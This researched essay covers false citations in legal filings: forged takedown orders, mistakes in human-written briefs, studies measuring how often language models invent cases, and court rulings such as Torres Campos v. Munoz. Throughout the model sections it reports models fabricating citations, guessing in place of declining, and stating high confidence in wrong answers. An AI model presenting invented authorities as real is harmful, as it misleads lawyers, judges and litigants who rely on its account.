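Search engines were another good target for fabricated court orders. If someone sends Google a court order finding a web page libelous, Google will often "deindex" the page, or leave it out of search results. No law requires Google to do this, and the order normally binds only the person who wrote the page.

In the summer of 2016 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, heard of a few fake court orders. According to Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, he then got copies of the orders from Lumen, a public archive of removal requests that Google and other companies receive. He used the case numbers to look up the courts' own records.

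The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles* reprints Volokh's introduction to the resulting study, which begins with a typical forgery. In 2016 Google received what looked like a Miami-Dade County judgment for the company MergeworthRX against Celia Ampel, a reporter who had written about the company. Google removed her article from its search results. But the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and MergeworthRX had never sued Ampel.

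Volokh found about 700 seemingly legitimate libel orders that people had sent to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016, and more than 200 that were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious.

| Scheme | Number found | Would the court's records expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged order | Over 90 | Yes, the court never issued it |
| Real order against a defendant who does not exist | Over 30 | Not easily, because the court was fooled too |
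| Real order against a real person who falsely admits to writing the page | Probably over 30 | Not easily, for the same reason |
| Real order stretched to cover newspaper articles or government documents | About 10 | Only if someone asks who wrote the pages |
| Real order after little or no effort to find the defendant | About 60 | Perhaps, if the file shows how the plaintiff searched |

Harvard Law School says close to 200 of 700 orders were suspicious. Volokh counts the suspicious orders in addition to the 700, which lowers their share from more than a quarter to a little over a fifth. That share is still approximate, because some of the forgeries date from after October 2016 and some of the 700 may involve frauds too subtle to notice.

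Google seems to have checked most submissions against court records and ignored most of the forgeries. The Ampel order was one of a few that got through. The frauds in the middle of the table are harder to detect. In these, a company sends a real court both the complaint and the defendant's confession, and the judge signs the order because the two sides appear to agree. Checking whether the order exists won't expose the fraud, because the court did issue it. Volokh notes that sealed cases cause a similar problem, because the court will not confirm what is in the file.

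Some forgers faced legal consequences. A judge convicted Garner Ted Aukerman of contempt over a fraudulent order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and a later post there reports that a man named Lichterman pleaded guilty after a forgery prosecution. Texas's attorney general sued a California company in 2017 for making a business of falsified orders, according to Lumen (2017). Forging orders could be profitable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders Aimed at Vanishing Posts* quotes a reporter asking why links from a $7,500 removal contract had appeared in a fake court order.

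### Slips in appellate briefs

The best evidence about ordinary legal work was found by accident. Liu and colleagues collected 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, so that they could plant errors in them and test automated checkers. They assumed that the originals were correct, but when they examined the apparent false alarms from one checker, based on GPT-5, they found that some were real mistakes the lawyers had made.

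The researchers list 17 such errors in 13 briefs. Seven are misspelled case names, such as *Plyer v. Doe* for *Plyler v. Doe*. Three are wrong volume numbers, including 624 for 642, and two are wrong page numbers. The other five are small misquotations, such as "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all".

Sixteen of these look like typing or reading errors. The exception is a patent brief that quotes the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision as calling a claim "so theoretical and broad", where the Court wrote "so abstract and sweeping". The wording is too different to be a typing error. The lawyer may have quoted from memory, or copied someone else's paraphrase and put quotation marks around it. The two phrases mean about the same thing, so there was little to gain from changing the wording on purpose.

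In three more cases the researchers could not find the cited decision on Westlaw but were not confident enough to call it nonexistent. Their caution was sensible, because each citation has a sign of ordinary carelessness:

- 715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010) gives the first series of the *Federal Supplement*, which ended in 1998. The writer probably left out "2d".
- *Ellis v. State*, 353 S.E.2 19 (Ga. 1987), is missing the "d" from "S.E.2d", the second series of the *South Eastern Reporter*.
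- 135 S. Ct. 940 (2013) combines a volume of Supreme Court decisions from 2014 and 2015 with the year 2013, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

A database search may return nothing whether a citation contains a mistake or was invented. Correcting a digit or searching for the parties' names usually finds the real decision behind a mistaken citation, but there was none behind *Varghese*.

The checker found no invented cases in these briefs, but it covered only about 300 excerpts, which contained roughly a thousand citations that the researchers had not altered. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to three invented citations per thousand, or about eighty among the 27,949 citations in the briefs that the researchers originally collected.

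Liu and colleagues also chose a favorable sample. They used appellate briefs because they expected the citations to be good, which left out trial courts, where most self-represented litigants file. They treated citations missing from CourtListener as genuine unless a flag from the checker made them look again, so an invented case with a Westlaw number could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Was fabrication rare, or rarely recorded?

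Inventing a citation by hand took little work. Anyone could make up two surnames, a volume and a page in under a minute, and would need the opinion itself only if someone asked for it. The thin record is usually explained by the work needed to forge a case by hand, but only a full opinion, like the ones LoDuca filed in *Mata*, took that much work.

More likely, the risk of being caught held people back. Opposing lawyers have a professional interest in reading the cases that hurt their clients, and a missing case is much harder to excuse than an overstated one. Before language models, someone also had to decide to lie, or make a mistake so large that it created a whole case. Schwartz did neither when he first collected his cases from ChatGPT, because a language model lets a lawyer cite invented cases through carelessness alone. This difference is the strongest reason to believe that invented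 cases really were rare before language models.

But courts probably recorded only a fraction of the false citations they saw. A judge who could not find a cited case could ignore it and decide the motion on the others. Even if the judge mentioned the problem, the ruling might never reach a free database. A clerk who knew that lawyers sometimes swap digits in a citation, such as 624 for 642, would suspect a typing error and might not spend an afternoon ruling out every possible correction.

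Opponents had little reason to press the point either. A lawyer who is paid only when a client wins explained in Litigation and Trial in 2012 that he would correct a misused precedent in his reply but would rarely ask for sanctions, because the motion would take unpaid hours and judges seldom granted one. Large corporate defendants could afford such motions more easily. In 2019 he still thought courts usually did no more than scold. A reply brief pointing out that a case does not exist stays on the docket, but a researcher would have to know where to look to find it.

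Nobody was counting invented citations in this period, either. Forged takedown orders had also seemed like isolated incidents until Volokh (2021) went through an archive of them. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, he writes that "the sheer magnitude and brazenness of these schemes surprised me." He could count them only because Google had been sending copies to Lumen for years. Invented citations had no such archive before 2023.

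The comparison is limited, because a forged court order had a paying customer and a recipient who might not check it, while a forged precedent had to get past an opponent. It does show that the absence of recorded cases is, by itself, poor evidence that none occurred.

The contrast with recent years is better evidence. On a single Friday in March 2026, six American courts issued opinions that noted fake citations or quotations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake* (2026). Four of the filings came from lawyers and two from self-represented litigants. Judges now look for such citations and report the ones they find, which accounts for some of the increase but is unlikely to account for all of it. If courts before 2022 had seen false citations at even a hundredth of that Friday's rate, they would have seen about fifteen a year,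 and some of those should have led to well-known rulings.

Fabrication was therefore probably rare, though nobody can say how rare. The human rate is harder to measure now because readers assume that a false citation came from a machine. Volokh thought AI was the likely cause in all six of the March cases, but he acknowledged that a person could have made the error directly. A fair estimate would require filings from before November 2022, ideally a random sample from trial courts that includes self-represented litigants, with someone checking every missing case on Westlaw.

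## How language models produce false citations, and how often

A language model produces true and false citations by the same process, and nothing in the text distinguishes them. How often a citation is false depends on the model, the area of law, and whether the model can look up the case first. Measured rates range from about 1 percent of citations to more than three quarters of answers.

### Why a model can cite a case that does not exist

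Developers train a language model to predict what text is likely to come next. The model writes a citation by making these predictions a few characters at a time. Much of a citation is predictable, because its parts always come in the same order and constrain one another. Volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, contains decisions from 2019, so a model trained on enough citations will tend to put 2019 after "925 F.3d", as ChatGPT did in the *Varghese* citation.

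No general pattern links a case to the volume and page where it is reported. Nothing about Roberto Mata's suit against an airline implies volume 678, page 443, so a model can reproduce those numbers only if its training text contained them often enough. Otherwise, it still outputs numbers, usually ones that fit the format. Liu and colleagues give the example of a false citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). Many real cases have that title, and the volume, court and year are consistent with one another, but that volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, which the Second Circuit also decided in 1993.

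*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors mathematically by relating them to a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every sentence, and sentences with a probability above some cutoff can be labeled true. If these labels are often wrong, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to false sentences, so it will also generate them. The paper proves that the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, provided that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the training text. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

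Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling, and very hard where the facts are arbitrary, as with birthdays. For arbitrary facts the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how inaccurate the model's probabilities are. With a large training set and a well-fitted model, only s matters much. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a newly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

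A reporter citation is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but it has far more than a birthday's 364 wrong answers, because the third series of the *Federal Reporter* alone has 999 volumes of more than a thousand pages each. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the proof, opens with an error similar to the fake case, a reference to an article that was never written.

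The theorem does not make fake cases inevitable. It applies to a model that developers have not yet trained to decline questions, and to questions with one right answer, whereas a lawyer's request for supporting cases can have many. A model could cite landmark decisions, whose citations appear in thousands of documents, and avoid routine rulings that appear in one or two.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) provides good evidence that models cite a law more accurately when they have seen more text about it. Alrajeh asked three free models, without search, which article of two data protection laws governs a given matter. On the European Union's GDPR, which a vast number of web pages discuss, they named the right article 94 to 100 percent of the time. On Saudi Arabia's newer and less discussed law, they were right 7 to 40 percent of the time and gave a wrong article in 60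 to 77 percent of answers. The Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a random guess would be more likely to be right on the Saudi law.

Asking in Arabic rather than English made little difference, so the weakness was in what the models had learned about the law, not the language. The wrong answers were also plausible. Among questions that had an answer, 40 percent of the wrong citations on the Saudi law were within three articles of the right one. Alrajeh did not measure how often each law appears in the training data, and limits on free accounts meant that only 372 of a planned 720 answers were collected. The gap between the two laws is still too wide to be explained by chance.

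### Answering instead of declining

A model that has not learned a citation could still output "I don't know." Developers train models further after the initial training, partly to make them do this. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for declining. On such a benchmark, an answer with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 and declining scores zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score.

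"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before answering and deducting points for mistakes. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores zero. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected score of −4. The model scores better by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. A lawyer would want a high t, since a false citation can lead to a sanction, while a missing one means some extra research. The claim that scoring causes hallucination rests on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment comparing models trained under the current and proposed rules.

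In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how often models decline to answer when they cannot search. They turned 1,000 American court opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, put them to 21 models, and compared the answers with the cases the courts had cited. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The court in that case had cited at least thirteen decisions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 on this kind of question.

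That score is a strict measure because it counts a real, relevant case as a mistake if the court did not cite it. An experienced New Jersey lawyer would not reproduce a court's exact list from memory either. How the models failed is more informative. For 20 of the 21 models, over 94 percent of low-scoring answers still named specific cases, and for GPT-5-mini the figure was 89 percent. Chen and colleagues call this the misleading answer rate, which differs from a fabrication rate because some of the named cases are real.

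The prompts had told the models to list the relevant citations directly, which discourages them from declining to answer, so Chen and colleagues reran two of the tasks on three open models with an added instruction not to guess. The misleading answer rate fell from 100 to 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98 percent for Mistral 7B. Almost none of the answers were correct under either instruction. Some invented citations therefore result from how the prompt is worded, and a user can reduce these by telling the model not to guess, but no instruction can make a model produce a citation it never learned.

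A model's stated confidence doesn't help much either. In Alrajeh's test, it averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for fabricated ones. Schwartz got the same kind of false assurance from ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

### Measured rates in drafted documents

The Princeton study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when someone asks ChatGPT for a brief. The researchers took real filings that contained false citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for relevant cases and an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It includes details of her part-time teaching, her debts and the parent she looks after.

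The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each had at some point been the default in the free version, so self-represented litigants and many lawyers would have used them. The models' documents contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the address belonged to a case with a different name.

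| Model | False citations | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 models | About 25% | 1 in 4 |
| GPT-4o, best mid-2024 release | 1.23% | 1 in 81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1 in 15 |

The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). It is surprising because OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when reasoning. But that claim is about hallucination in general, and a model can improve on most questions while getting worse at writing long legal documents full of case names.

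Newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Less familiar cases make the output harder to check, since a judge may not recognize them. They may also improve the argument, because they can be closer to the facts of the dispute.

The rarity of the cited cases does not explain the differences in error rates between models. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases and still got a quarter of its citations wrong, while the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, and one of them had the lowest error rate. Rarity probably does matter within a single model, as the Saudi results suggest, but the Princeton experiment does not identify what causes the differences between models.

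Liu and colleagues' description of the experiment does not mention web search. If the models could not search, the reported rates may overstate how often ChatGPT produces false citations with search turned on. The prompts also came from filings that contained errors, so they may have been harder than typical requests. But the count excludes altered quotations and misstated holdings, so the share of citations with any error is higher. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.1.

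Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how much such a count can miss. They put 350 questions to 15 models without internet access and classified 5,140 citations in the answers, mostly to numbered laws and articles. Only 53.2 percent were correct. Another 45.2 percent named a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent named one that does not exist. Checking only whether each provision exists would therefore have passed more than 98 percent of the citations.

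The share of nonexistent provisions is low partly because laws number their articles with few gaps. If a statute's articles run from 1 to 200, a wrong number usually still matches a real article, much as an invented page number in a printed reporter usually falls within a real case. A low rate of nonexistent authorities in one legal system is therefore weak evidence that models are more reliable there.

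GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent of its Colombian citations right, compared with 23.1 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 also did the grading, which could have biased the results, but a legal expert and two students who checked a sample agreed with its verdicts on citations 91 percent of the time. It also graded its own answers more harshly than they did.

### What search changes

A model with a search tool sends a query to a database or the web, receives documents, and uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps because copying a citation from a page is much easier for the model than reconstructing it from training.

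A model that can search may still make errors. It may answer without searching, or the search may return nothing useful, leaving it with the same incentive to guess as a model without search. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers models with search. The model may also garble a detail or merge two sources while writing, or find the right case and misdescribe it.

False citations are easier to measure when they are web addresses, because a program can test whether a link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all with web search, gave in response to questions about finance, science and technology. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had never saved a copy.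 By that measure, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses were invented, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed.

Systems that searched more did not reliably invent fewer web addresses. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8 percent for models that searched more simply. Nearly all of that difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 percent, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent. Rao and colleagues could not inspect either system, but they suspect that some systems combine the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened.

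Given a tool for testing links, three large models ended up with fewer than 1 percent dead links. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

A subtler failure occurs when a search returns cases that are close but wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested a similar problem with 5,314 multiple-choice questions, which the models had to answer without searching. Each question contained a passage from a real opinion in which a court cites a case, with the court's summary of the holding blanked out, and the models had to select the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none".

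The six generative models nevertheless selected a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was wrong 67 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 81 percent, although both were current in October 2026. These were mostly small, inexpensive models running with little reasoning, and stronger ones might decline more often. Still, the models had more help than a search engine would provide, because the list included the option to decline.

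The best-known figures for the research products that lawyers pay for are now old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, with the method fixed in advance. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of questions. They did so less often than GPT-4, but far too often to match the "hallucination-free" citations that some vendors advertised. These percentages are not comparable with Princeton's, because they count whole answers and include those that cite a real source for something it does not support.

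In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI systems were more accurate than lawyers and that the legal products were better than ChatGPT at citing sources. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent, so the results cannot show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved. Vals also did not test drafting court papers or producing formatted citations, the tasks that matter most here.

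Products with search still contribute to bad filings. Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. With search, the remaining errors are more likely to concern what a case says than whether it exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem." It proposes judging a model by whether the authority it cites supports the point in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of the case.

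### A brief with twenty citations

If a model writes a brief with 20 citations and nobody checks them, a false citation rate of 6.57 percent gives the brief about a 74 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. This assumes that each citation has the same chance of being false, regardless of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is then 0.9343 to the 20th power, or about 26 percent. At GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23 percent, the chance of at least one false citation is about 22 percent.

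A brief's chance of containing a false citation depends on the number of citations as well as the error rate. At a rate of 1.23 percent, a brief with 40 citations has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one false citation. A model with a lower error rate can therefore put false citations in more briefs if it cites more cases.

This calculation assumes that false citations occur independently, but they probably cluster, because a model that has learned little about one area of law will make repeated mistakes in a brief on that subject. In Alrajeh's test, 82 of the 90 fabricated citations were to the Saudi law. The invented opinions in *Mata* cited one another. Liu and colleagues do not report how the false citations were distributed among their documents, so the amount of clustering in ordinary briefs is unknown, but its effect can be calculated. In each row below, every brief has 20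 citations and 6.57 percent of all citations are false.

| How the false citations are distributed | Briefs with at least one | Average number in those briefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 74% | 1.8 |
| Half the briefs have a 13.1% rate, the rest have none | 47% | 2.8 |
| A fifth of the briefs have a 32.9% rate, the rest have none | 20% | 6.6 |
| A few briefs are entirely false, the rest have none | 7% | 20 |

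The true share for GPT-5.1 is therefore probably below 74 percent, perhaps well below for common subjects, and higher for obscure ones. Clustering also affects how easy the errors are to find. An opposing lawyer who checked three random citations in a brief with at least one false citation would find a false one about 25 percent of the time if the errors were independent, and about 70 percent of the time if they were concentrated in a fifth of the briefs.

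## How a false citation travels from a draft into a court order

An opposing lawyer who checks even a few citations can catch a false one before it gets past the brief. In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, the opposing lawyer apparently checked none and wrote two nonexistent cases into an order that the court then signed. In an opinion of March 5, 2026, Justice Martin Buchanan of the California Court of Appeal traced how this happened. The State Bar of California reprints the opinion in *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of course materials for lawyers.

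### Torres Campos v. Munoz

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in July 2022. The judgment divided their property but did not mention pets. Two years later Torres asked the family court in San Diego for shared custody of a pet named Kyra and visits with her. Munoz's cousin, a lawyer named Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented Munoz for free.

According to Munoz, the first false case came from a Reddit article about pet custody that a paralegal friend had sent her. Its author, a blogger and animal rescuer called Sassafras Patterdale, described "Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926" as a "watershed" decision of the California Supreme Court. The court had supposedly held that custody decisions must consider the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved. No such decision exists. The citation belongs to *People v. Mozingo*, a 1983 criminal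 case. Buchanan did not determine where Patterdale got *Twigg*, so it may or may not have come from a language model.

Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer to refuse the request, and cited *Twigg* and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995) 33 Cal.App.4th 1572. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986, has a different citation, and concerns financial support for a husband too ill with lupus to work. Munoz then cited *Twigg* to the court in her declaration, a written statement of evidence, and added that the precedent "applies to pet custody". A declaration is supposed to contain facts the witness knows, so a lawyer checking the other side's authorities might not look for precedents there.

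Torres filed a reply that disputed Munoz's facts but didn't mention *Twigg*. The reply was probably the best chance to stop the false citation. Torres's lawyer had two documents that cited *Twigg*, and the citation hurt Torres's case. Avianca's lawyers had no more than that when they went looking for *Varghese*.

On September 19, 2024, a court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge with both sides' consent, heard Torres and Munoz testify. Nobody made a transcript. The commissioner denied visits and told the lawyer for Torres, the losing party, to write up the ruling. The lawyer wrote that the court "notes" *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as cases requiring it to consider the parties' well-being and stability. The commissioner approved the draft as matching the oral ruling.

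It isn't clear how *Teegarden* got into that draft. Bonar had cited it in her letter, but Buchanan mentions no court filing that cited it before the order. Either someone brought it up at the hearing or Torres's lawyer took it from the letter. Bonar could not recall whether anyone had argued the two cases, and without a transcript there is no way to find out.

Torres appealed but did not file an opening brief, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in August 2025. When Torres asked the court to revive it, Bonar cited both cases again, this time to show that the legal question was not new. The court refused. Torres then made a second request, about a year after the hearing, and finally reported that the two cases were "invented case law".

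Bonar answered that both were "valid, published precedents" and that Torres's failure to find them showed incompetence. She supplied two more citations for *Twigg*, to other sets of books that print California decisions, and an exact date, July 5, 1984. The date was false, and neither citation led to a case called *Twigg*. For *Teegarden* she switched to the real 1986 decision and called the earlier citation a typing error. This was a clever defense, since a mistyped citation usually refers to a real case. But the 1986 decision was about spousal support, and she had cited *Teegarden* on custody.

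The court revived the appeal and ordered Bonar to produce a copy of *Twigg*, much as Castel had ordered LoDuca to produce *Varghese*. Bonar admitted that *Twigg* did not exist. She said she had assumed that "the citations had already been vetted" because the case was in the trial court's official record. At oral argument she said she had no paid subscription to a research service at the time and may have got false details from AI tools.

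Bonar was relying on the order, Torres's lawyer had relied on Bonar or on the commissioner, and the commissioner had relied on Torres's lawyer. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* points out that each document made the case look more legitimate in the next. Mixon's *Citation Laundering* names the process. Mixon is the managing attorney of another California appellate court, and courts have reason to worry that a fake case repeated often enough could pass into accepted law. The authorities Jefferson complained of came to hang "on one another" over two centuries of copying, while in this case it took three people a few months.

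### Why Torres could not complain

Buchanan agreed with Torres that the order was defective. A family court has discretion over who keeps a pet, but a judge who relies "in material part" on nonexistent cases abuses that discretion, even if a properly reasoned decision might have reached the same result.

Torres lost anyway because of a doctrine called forfeiture. An appeals court ordinarily will not consider an objection that a party could have made in the trial court but didn't. The rule gives the trial judge a chance to correct a mistake while it is still easy to fix. It also discourages lawyers from keeping quiet about an error so that they can raise it on appeal if they lose.

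Torres had kept quiet, and his own lawyer had also written and submitted the order. Buchanan held that the lawyer had a duty to verify every citation in it, whoever had cited the case first. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture but thought that doing so would excuse her breach. It left the order in place and fined Bonar $5,000.

Torres's lawyer had some reason to leave the cited cases in her draft. The commissioner had told her to record a ruling, and a drafter who quietly removes authorities she dislikes is no longer doing that. But she could have looked the cases up and told the commissioner what she found, which would have taken minutes. It is harder to accept that Munoz kept her order even though her side introduced the false cases, while Torres lost an argument that the court thought was correct.

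The false citation may not be why Torres lost Kyra. The order also contained a finding that he had no substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited her in the past year, and that finding needed no precedent. Torres also argued that courts should decide pet custody by a test with several factors, but the court would not consider that argument without a record of the hearing.

### Shahid v. Esaam

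A Georgia court had thrown out a similar order eight months earlier. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, had moved to Texas after they separated, and he notified her "by publication", a public notice that courts allow when a diligent search has failed to find someone. The trial court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

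Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the order "purports to have been prepared" by Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Lynch had cited the same two cases that appear in the order when she opposed Shahid's request, and all seven cases cited in that document appear to be fictitious. She probably copied the two cases from that filing into a draft order, which the judge then signed. Watkins declined to make a finding about who put them in the order, because his court corrects legal errors and does not decide disputed facts. He could also only speculate that Lynch had used AI.

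Shahid reported the two cases in her appeal. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were bad. Seven were to cases that do not exist, and four were to real cases about something else. One of the invented cases supported a demand that Shahid pay attorney's fees for the appeal. The decision came out on June 30, 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* noted that its author had never seen a court say that a judge had included such a citation.

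Like Torres, Shahid had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the order itself rebutted the presumption, because both cases it cited were fictitious and the court could not meaningfully review a ruling that rested on them. The court vacated the order, told the trial judge to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500.

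Buchanan cited *Shahid* with approval, and the two results are consistent because Shahid's side had not written the order she was challenging. But the two false cases were in Lynch's opposition before the judge ruled, so Shahid could perhaps have objected then. Watkins did not discuss whether she had, though a court as strict about forfeiture as California's might have asked.

### What a judge looks for in a proposed order

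The dog order was a proposed order, which is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. The Georgia order apparently was one too. Busy trial courts use proposed orders a lot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* calls them "pretty common" in some kinds of proceedings, and Buchanan accepted that judges often have to rely on them.

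A judge or law clerk who writes a ruling has to explain what each cited case decided, and would naturally open the case to do so. A proposed order moves this task outside the judge's office. The judge still reads the draft, but mainly to check that it matches the decision. The San Diego commissioner approved the draft on that basis. If an oral ruling mentions *Twigg*, a draft that cites *Twigg* accurately records the ruling, and a judge who carefully compares the two will find no error.

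The other side's lawyer is not much of a safeguard against false citations in a draft order. A losing lawyer has a motive to object, but may read the draft mostly for places where it goes beyond what the judge said. In San Diego, the losing lawyer wrote the draft, and Bonar, who had won, had little reason to object because it repeated authorities she had supplied herself.

A judge can rely on a fictitious case even after the other side objects, if no one in the judge's office looks it up. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras*, a mother had asked for a protective order for her son against his father. The father's closing brief contained fictitious case law, and her lawyers pointed this out "directly and swiftly". The trial judge denied her request and relied on a fictitious case in doing so, according to the headline of Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious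 Case" Submitted by Lawyer*.

Under California's judicial standards, since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including anything that other people prepare for them. The Court of Appeal read the standard as applying, on its face, only if the judge or court staff use AI, so it doesn't cover a commissioner who signs a lawyer's draft without using AI. Eight days after the *Torres Campos* opinion, the court added to a footnote that checking the citations in lawyers' proposed orders is "equally important".

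Judge Emadi of the Superior Court of Fulton County, Georgia, has made the people who write drafts responsible for checking the citations. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) covers proposed orders as well as briefs, and applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants. This may make drafters more careful, but it doesn't require a second person to read a proposed order, and both Torres's lawyer and Lynch already had a duty to check.

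### Creditors Adjustment Bureau v. All Season Power

The reply brief in *Mata* exposed the false cases, but in *Creditors Adjustment Bureau, Inc. v. All Season Power LLC*, a federal case in Los Angeles, the lawyer writing the reply repeated one.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions* quotes a February 13, 2026 order by Magistrate Judge Stephanie Christensen. After the plaintiff had filed a brief opposing a motion and the defendant had filed its reply, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that the opposing brief contained four false citations, one to a nonexistent case and three with invented quotations from real cases. The lawyer said some of the research appeared to have "relied upon artificial intelligence".

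The defendant's lawyer then disclosed that the reply cited one of the same items, which Christensen identified as the nonexistent case. The lawyer called this inadvertent and said that the defense had not used AI. Christensen said they had "merely followed Plaintiff's counsel over the cliff". Neither side asked for sanctions, which is understandable since both had cited the case, and Christensen only warned them.

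If the defense lawyer's account is right, one side's use of AI was enough to put the same false case in both sides' briefs. A lawyer with a short deadline can respond to a precedent without opening the decision, relying on the opponent's description to argue that the facts were different or that the rule doesn't apply. This is worse for a judge than a false citation in one brief, because two opponents who both discuss a case seem to agree that it exists. Here the false case went no further only because the side that introduced it admitted the error. Christensen's order, as quoted, does not explain what prompted the plaintiff's lawyer to look again.

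### False authorities that start in the judge's office

Sometimes the false citations come from the judge rather than a lawyer. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute from Vijayawada in southern India, a junior trial judge cited four earlier rulings that did not exist. The judge told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that the citations came from an AI tool and had seemed genuine. The High Court let the order stand because it found the legal principles in the order correct. Buchanan rejected that kind of reasoning in California, where relying on fake cases is an error whatever the outcome. India's Supreme Court went further than either court, saying in February 2026 that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct and not simply a mistake.

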